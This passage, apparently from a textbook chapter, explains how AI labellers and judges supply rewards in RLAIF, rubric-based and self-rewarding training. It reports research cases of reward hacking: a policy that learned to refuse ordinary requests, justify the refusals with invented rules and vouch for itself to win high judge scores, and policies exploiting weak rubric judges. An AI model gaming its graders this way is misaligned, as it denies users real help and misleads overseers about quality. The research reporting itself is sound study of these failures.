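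To compare two summaries, the labeller first wrote an explanation of which was better. The program added this explanation to the prompt and read the labeller's probabilities for "1" and "2" to get a soft label. It then repeated the process with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the two labels.

The second pass was necessary because the order of the summaries affected the labeller's choice. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, in 18% of pairs. A smaller version did so in 21% of pairs, and Extra Small in 56%. In these cases, the large model nearly always chose the summary shown first, while the two smaller models nearly always chose the one shown second.

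Averaging a labeller's probabilities over both orders of the answers prevents a bias towards the first answer from creating a false preference, but the bias still removes information. For example, a labeller that would give A a probability of 73% if order had no effect might give it 95% when A comes first and 27% when A comes second. The average is 61%, so A is still ahead, but by less than it should be. With a stronger bias, the average approaches 50% and the reward model learns almost nothing from the pair.

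PaLM 2 Large chose the same summary as the human labeller in 78% of comparisons. People agree with one another on 73% to 77% of comparisons in that dataset, but Lee and colleagues tested the model only on pairs where the human had been confident, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The model's agreement with people was lower on helpfulness (69%) and harmlessness (72%).

Human evaluators then judged the trained policies:

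| Measure | RLAIF | RLHF | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate against the supervised model | 71% | 73% | – |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% | – |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate against the supervised model | 63% | 64% | – |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% | – |
| Harmless dialogue: share of answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 91% | 78% | 64% |

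In direct comparisons with RLHF, RLAIF won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue, neither significantly different from 50%. On these two tasks, AI labels were about as useful as human ones. RLAIF had a larger advantage on harmlessness, but a useless refusal gets a full score on that measure, so the result does not show that the RLAIF policy was the better assistant. An AI judge helped choose the final checkpoint of every policy, including those trained on human labels.

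The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, with 74% accuracy against 79% on summaries and 68% against 76% on helpfulness. The policies trained with the two kinds of reward model were still equally good, so a reward model's accuracy again did not predict its value in training.

Lee and colleagues also compared two labelling prompts. The more detailed prompt, which asked for reasoning, raised the labeller's agreement with people from 76% to 78%. Oddly, the reward model trained on those labels was less accurate than the one trained on labels from the simpler prompt (74% against 78%), but the policy trained against it won 59% of direct comparisons with the other policy, or 55% after correction for length. The experiment compared only two policies, so the result is only suggestive.

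### A labeller no larger than the policy

In the main experiment, the policy could have improved simply because a much stronger model was supervising it. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summarisation task with PaLM 2 Extra Small as the labeller. This model agreed with people on only 63% of comparisons, and its choice depended on the position of the summaries in more than half of all pairs.

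The policy still beat the supervised model 68% of the time. Corrected for length, the figure was 59%, the same as with the large labeller. A weak labeller can probably work because errors in different directions tend to cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons, while even a slight tendency to choose the better summary adds up. A labeller the same size as the policy was enough, at least for short summaries, although the two had been trained differently, the labeller to follow general instructions and the policy to summarise Reddit posts.

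### Learning from a strong model's answers instead

A weaker model can also learn by imitating a strong model's answers, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. In 2023, developers trained many open models first on answers from GPT-3.5 and then on feedback from GPT-4, a stronger model. The models improved in the second step, but the improvement could have come from the use of feedback or from the switch to a stronger model.

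In 2024, Sharma, Keh and colleagues, in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, separated these explanations. They used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and compared four ways of training on them:

| Training | First 10% of prompts | Other 90% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak answers | GPT-3.5's answers | GPT-3.5's answers |
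| Weak answers, then feedback | GPT-3.5's answers | GPT-4's comparisons |
| Strong answers | GPT-4's answers | GPT-4's answers |
| Strong answers, then feedback | GPT-4's answers | GPT-4's comparisons |

The feedback runs used only a tenth of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning because its benefits level off quickly. GPT-4 labelled the training comparisons and also judged the final test, AlpacaEval, with the same wording. The models trained on feedback were therefore optimising almost exactly what the test measured.

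Adding feedback to weak answers raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for most of the base models. But training on strong answers alone did as well or better for every model, and adding feedback to strong answers helped little or not at all. The pattern was similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that feedback can only reinforce answers that appear in the comparisons. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, the teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Almost none of the student's answers were as good as the teacher's, so training the student to imitate the teacher worked better than training it on comparisons between its own answers.

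Most of these experiments used DPO, but one used PPO with a reward model, starting from Mistral 7B trained on GPT-3.5's answers. PPO gained at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO and roughly 20 for supervised training on GPT-4's answers. The PPO runs had limited compute, which probably reduced their gains, so they are weak evidence about standard RLAIF.

As the judge, GPT-4 may also have favoured models that had learned to imitate it, because language models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. But using the same judge for training and testing favours models trained on its feedback. The experiment cannot show which effect was larger, and human evaluators would have been a useful check.

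### What the objection leaves standing

Sharma and colleagues' result does not undermine Lee and colleagues' finding that AI and human labels were about equally useful. Both policies in that comparison started from the same supervised model, so a weak starting point would have helped both. The objection applies more to the 71% win rate over that supervised model, which had learned from summaries written by Reddit users. Training it on PaLM 2 Large's summaries might have produced much of the same gain, but Lee and colleagues did not try this.

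The objection is also weaker when there is no stronger model to imitate. This is true for the developers of the most capable model, and it was true in the same-size test.

Sharma and colleagues do not extend their claim to human feedback, because people find it much harder to write an excellent answer than to recognise one. They also expect AI feedback to be useful when the comparisons include good enough answers, and for aims such as safety that go beyond following instructions. But if a developer wants a small model to answer ordinary requests well, it is sensible to try training it on good answers from a strong model first.

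### Errors that AI labels pass on

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons have high noise and low bias, while the reverse is true of AI comparisons. Suppose that a concise answer is always better than a padded one, but hurried people mistakenly choose the padded one 30% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices still scores the concise answer 0.85 higher, and more comparisons make that estimate more reliable. If an AI labeller chooses the padded answer 60% of the time, the reward model scores the padded answer 0.41 higher, and a million more comparisons from that labeller would not correct the error.

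People have biases too, so an AI labeler's biases should be judged against theirs. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, for example, training with AI labels lengthened summaries only slightly more than training with human labels did. Summaries averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 161 after training with human labels and 164 after training with AI labels.

The judgments of both people and AI models depend on how the developer asks for them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared ratings of single answers with direct choices between the same answers, and reports that the two conflicted in 60% of comparisons for both human and AI annotators. Replacing people with an AI labeller therefore does not remove this inconsistency.

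Language models' preference for their own answers is more specific to AI labels. It is most obviously harmful when the completions come from several models, including the labeller or a closely related model. In standard RLAIF the policy writes both completions, so the labeller can't choose its own. It could still favour the completion closer to its own style, and reinforcement learning would then amplify that style.

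The figures for order bias come from 2023 models and may be too high for a good labeller today. Lambert reports that developers now train leading models extensively for judging, and that most projects no longer need a specialised judge, although biases remain. A bias in AI labels is also easy to correct once somebody notices it, because the developer can change the instructions and relabel everything.

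### Dividing the labels between people and AI

AI comparisons cost much less than human ones. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI comparison cost 6 cents, including judging the two responses in both orders, and that a human one cost 67 cents. By 2026, according to Lambert, an AI comparison costs less than 1 cent, while a human one costs $1 or more and sometimes over $10.

Constitutional AI used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. Pooling the two kinds of label for the same task may achieve little. When Lee and colleagues added AI labels to human ones for summarisation, the policy beat the supervised model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. They suggest, but did not test, using far more AI labels than human ones, or running RLAIF first and then collecting human comparisons of the improved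 policy's answers.

A third approach is to send the hard comparisons to people and most of the rest to an AI. Lambert reports that when evaluation covers more than chat, for example reasoning, this split gives the best results. If a developer needs 100,000 comparisons and sends 10% of them to people at $1 each, the total cost is less than $11,000, compared with $100,000 for human labels alone.

Soft labels near 0.5 identify the hard cases where the labeller is unsure, but not those where it confidently prefers a padded answer. A developer would therefore also want people to label a random sample of the pairs on which the AI was confident. If the AI chose the longer answer in 65% of those pairs and people did so in 55%, the developer could use the difference to measure the bias and correct for it. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun describes 2026 work that provides theoretical guarantees for recovering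 human preferences from many biased AI labels and a small number of good human ones.

Published research only partly shows how large companies combine human and AI comparisons. Lambert writes that leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, although academic studies find that AI comparisons perform about as well. NVIDIA uses both. No study has focused on the best balance across a broad range of tasks. Lambert advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human data as a project grows.

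### Claude's 2026 constitution

Anthropic still trains its Claude models with a constitution. The 2022 version was a list of short principles that the researchers chose informally for an experiment. The January 2026 version mostly explains Anthropic's reasons. It is more than 35,000 tokens long, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026).

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a model on an unexplained rule can have unwanted effects in other situations. For example, if Claude were trained always to recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic, it might learn that protecting itself matters more than meeting the person's needs. Anthropic therefore keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters and otherwise relies mainly on Claude's judgment.

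Askell and colleagues write that the constitution has a "crucial role in our training process". *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's accompanying announcement, says that Anthropic uses the constitution at various stages of training. Claude also uses it to generate several kinds of training data, including material that helps later models understand the constitution, conversations in which it might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers.

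The rankings could be used in the same way as the AI comparisons of 2022, while the other kinds of data are closer to supervised fine-tuning or further pretraining. Models also seem to learn the text itself. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt, and Willison reports that Askell confirmed the document had been part of the model's training.

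In the announcement, Anthropic does not say whether the rankings train a separate reward model, which model produces them, how the company checks them for bias, or what share of the comparisons still comes from people. It also does not explain how a labeller would apply such a long document to a single pair of answers. In 2022 each comparison used one short principle, and Bai and colleagues published the principles, the prompts and the number of labels.

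## Scoring answers with an AI judge during training

An AI judge is a language model that scores each completion during reinforcement learning, as soon as the policy has written it, whereas an AI labeller finishes its work before reinforcement learning begins. The judge's scores replace the reward model's, and the rest of the training loop stays the same. In the simplest version, the developer doesn't collect comparisons or train a reward model.

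### One summary through direct RLAIF

Lee and colleagues call the simplest version direct RLAIF. Suppose the policy has just summarised a Reddit post. The program gives the judge the post and the summary, with instructions to act as an expert rater and score the summary from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). The prompt ends with "SCORE:". The program then reads the probability that the judge gives to each number as the next token, rescales the ten probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates the expected score:

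s(x, y) = Σ i · P(i | x, y), for i from 1 to 10

If the judge gives 20% probability to a score of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the expected score is 7.1. The program then maps the scale onto the range from −1 to 1, which turns 7.1 into 0.36.

Averaging preserves small differences between summaries. A second summary with probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10% for the same three numbers gets 6.7. The most likely number is 7 for both summaries, so a program that used only that number would score them equally.

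The update is REINFORCE with a value model as the baseline. If the value model predicted 0.10 before a token, that token's advantage is 0.26 (ignoring the KL penalty), and the update makes the token more likely.

Lee and colleagues compared this method with ordinary RLAIF on summaries, using PaLM 2 Extra Small as the judge in one case and as the labeller in the other. Human evaluators chose between the results:

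| Comparison | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Direct RLAIF against the supervised model | 74% | 65% |
| RLAIF with a trained reward model against the supervised model | 68% | 59% |
| Direct RLAIF against RLAIF with a trained reward model | 60% | 56% |

They suggest two reasons for the advantage. The judge scores the policy's answers directly instead of through a reward model that imitates it imperfectly, and there is no reward model to become outdated as the policy changes. The advantage may also come from judging one summary at a time. When this small model compared two summaries, its choice depended on their order more than half the time, an error that cannot occur when it scores each summary alone. The experiment does not test these explanations separately.

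On helpful dialogue, the policy trained with direct RLAIF won 66% of comparisons with the starting model. The judge was the same checkpoint as the starting model, so the policy improved without feedback from a stronger model.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A generative reward model writes text, usually including its reasoning, before it gives a verdict. It can be an ordinary language model prompted to judge, or one trained to do so. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained one on its own reasoning. They had the model explain which of two answers was better and checked its verdict against the recorded choice. They then used DPO to make explanations with correct verdicts more likely than those with incorrect ones.

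This raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 68% to 74% on comparisons like those in its training data. A Bradley–Terry reward model was about as accurate on those comparisons but clearly less accurate on unfamiliar kinds. Simply fine-tuning the generative model on the explanations with correct verdicts did not help. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) criticises the assumption that training on correct verdicts teaches sound reasoning, since a judge with only two options can often be right for a bad reason.

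These tests measured only the judges' accuracy. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well judges train a policy. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of these scores. Some learned to give a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's.

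Each small judge then supplied the rewards for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, for up to 1,200 steps. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The agreement figures below use a scale on which 100 is perfect:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold scores as training continued |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
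| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement did not predict whether training with it led to overoptimisation. The judge with the highest agreement led to overoptimisation, while the one with the lowest did not appear to. Adding a KL penalty did not fix the policies trained with non-reasoning judges.

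However, the rising gold scores were misleading. Yixin Liu and colleagues read more than 100 completions from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. The policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests, justify the refusal with an invented rule, and vouch for its own answer. The gold judge gave these useless answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this behavior.

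The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training. As the judge for Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, it preferred this policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The small judges may have picked up the gold judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning. GPT-4.1 also comes from OpenAI and may share some of those weaknesses, so a second AI judge is not always an independent check.

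Letting the judge reason before it scores does not always help either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter policies with judges of the same size and rated the results on an Elo scale. With trained judges, the policy's rating peaked at 961 when the judge answered immediately and at 803 when it reasoned first. The rating of the policy with the trained reasoning judge later fell to 501, below the 542 that a policy with an untrained reasoning judge reached at the same step.

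### Rubrics: a checklist for each prompt

A single score from 1 to 10 leaves the judge to decide what matters. A rubric spells this out as a list of criteria for one particular prompt. The judge decides whether the completion meets each criterion, and the program combines the verdicts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted average:

r(x, y) = Σ w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

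Here c_j is 1 if the completion meets criterion j and 0 if it does not. The weight w_j is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall that the answer should avoid. Suppose a user asks how to treat a sprained ankle, and the policy writes three answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains when to see a doctor (essential) | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
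| Recommends rest (important) | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mentions the usual recovery time (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Avoids advising the user to run on it (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 |

Answer C scores highest despite its harmful advice because its points on the other criteria make up for it. A and B fail in different ways but get the same reward. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) also criticise this weakness of adding up points. Their method gives more influence to criteria that distinguish the current completions from one another.

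Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, which worked better than the weighted average. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Stronger models wrote the rubrics from reference answers. Compared with a plain rating from 1 to 10, rubrics gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

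A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training prompts from HealthBench, helps show where the gain came from:

| Source of the reward | Score on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

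Giving the judge a reference answer accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%, and turning that answer into a rubric accounts for the rest. The HealthBench results probably overstate the method's benefit, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, and the test also uses rubrics. The multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem, and the gain on them was much smaller.

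In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small Qwen model with five different judges and got substantially different results. Averaging the judges' scores did no better than using the best judge alone. Giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out completions on which the judges strongly disagreed did better than any judge alone.

### One model as writer and judge

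In self-rewarding training, the policy also judges its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt and score them, then used DPO to train it on the resulting preferences. The updated model wrote and judged the next set of answers. After three rounds, it beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. It had also become a better judge, whereas a frozen reward model cannot improve during training.

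A model that judges its own answers has the same mistaken beliefs when judging as when writing. If it wrongly believes that a bridge opened in 1932, it will tend to write that date and then approve it. Training makes the mistake more frequent, and nothing in the loop supplies the right date. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, found that models give too much reward to their confident mistakes, and that this bias grows during training.

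A related method rewards an answer for matching the model's other answers to the same question. If a model answers 16 in 60% of its attempts and the correct answer is 14, this reward pushes it towards 16. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that such training at first improved models about as much as training on correct answers. Later, the models learned to give consistent answers instead of correct ones, which risked a collapse in performance.

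Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how many errors the loop can tolerate. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety prompts and used GPT-5 as the standard of quality. The model's own judgments initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. The researchers then reversed some of the correct judgments to lower that figure:

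| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in answer quality after three rounds (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no added errors) | +2.3 |
| 80.6% | +0.3 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 |

To measure how much of the damage came from the loop itself, they repeated the test with a frozen copy of the model as the judge. The first update was the same in both versions. After that, at 72.1% agreement, quality fell another 12.8 points when the judge changed with the policy, but only 0.1 points when it stayed frozen. Most of the later damage therefore came from training the judge on its own errors. The level of agreement at which training starts to fail varies with the model and the task, so 80% is not a general threshold.

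### Policies that learn to please the judge

A frozen judge prevents this feedback, but the policy can still learn what the judge wrongly accepts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (gpt-oss-120b). Every 25 updates, they used three leading models from different companies to check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as wrong if all three models disagreed with it.

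With the weak judge, the share of wrong new marks rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. Both judges made similar mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer didn't state, or accepted text that was only roughly on topic.

The reward from the weak judge kept rising, so it didn't show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no other judge. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it gave those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 updates of the point where the three-model panel's scores peaked.

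Incomplete rubrics caused problems that a more accurate judge did not fix. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three leading models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual accuracy and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so the policy had learned to include more. The researchers had the resources for only one run per configuration, but without the rubric, the untrained policy was preferred in all four.

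Testing a judge for flaws before training helps only partly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that such tests show what a judge would accept, but not how often the policy will try it. Hard prompts make the problem worse under GRPO. If seven of eight completions are genuine attempts that fail and the eighth fools the judge, training strongly reinforces the eighth.

### Choosing between a judge and a trained reward model

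A trained reward model usually takes less compute to run than an AI judge. It processes a completion once and outputs a number, while a reasoning judge may generate hundreds of tokens before giving a score. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge in the gpt-oss experiment generated an average of 982 tokens per score. Yixin Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge.

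Comparing completions in pairs takes even more computation. Scoring eight completions separately takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair takes 28, and training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a scheme in which the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of completions. For example, comparing each of eight completions with the next one in a ring takes eight comparisons.

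The cost can still be modest for a small project. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on a Gemini 3 Flash judge for 50 training steps. Each step used 32 prompts with eight completions per prompt, so the judge scored 12,800 completions at roughly a tenth of a cent each. At the same price, judging two million completions would cost about $1,900.

A judge is much easier to redirect than a reward model, because a developer can change the standard by editing the prompt or rubric instead of relabelling comparisons and retraining. A general-purpose judge also doesn't depend on a set of old completions that can become outdated, which is the advantage that Lee and colleagues emphasise. A judge trained on stored answers can become outdated in the same way as a reward model. But even a general-purpose judge's weaknesses stay the same while the policy is trained against it, as the rising share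 of wrong marks from GPT-4o-mini shows.

The evidence on whether AI judges resist exploitation is mixed. *GLM-5* describes generative reward models as more robust to exploitation than trained models that output only a score, but also as noisier. In Yixin Liu and colleagues' experiment, policies exploited the non-reasoning judges, which work much like ordinary reward models, sooner than the reasoning judges. But the reasoning judges resisted exploitation longer only as measured by the gold judge's scores, which the policies had learned to inflate. A judge's written reasons are easier to inspect than a score alone, but they do not guarantee that the score is right.

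### Judges in recent model reports

Several developers of open-weight models now use AI judges for tasks without checkable answers. DeepSeek has gone furthest. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it no longer uses conventional reward models for these tasks. Instead, the policy judges completions using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write and to judge. This resembles self-rewarding training, but DeepSeek also uses a small, varied set of human annotations, which can correct errors the policy makes in both writing and judging.

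NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a separate judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters that was trained for judging. The judge describes the strengths and weaknesses of two completions, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. NVIDIA compared every pair of completions for the same prompt, despite the extra compute, to get a better training signal. It also rewarded shorter responses. In the earlier Nemotron 3 Nano project, responses had grown quickly during training, mostly because the policy wrote longer reasoning that was not shown to the judge.

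StepFun's judge for open-ended requests, described in *Step 3.5 Flash*, is also a generative reward model, and it gives overly long answers a lower reward. For research reports, the judge marks each criterion in a rubric as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5, combines generative reward models with fixed rules and trained reward models, so that each can compensate for the others' weaknesses. It also uses high-quality human-written answers to guide the model's style.
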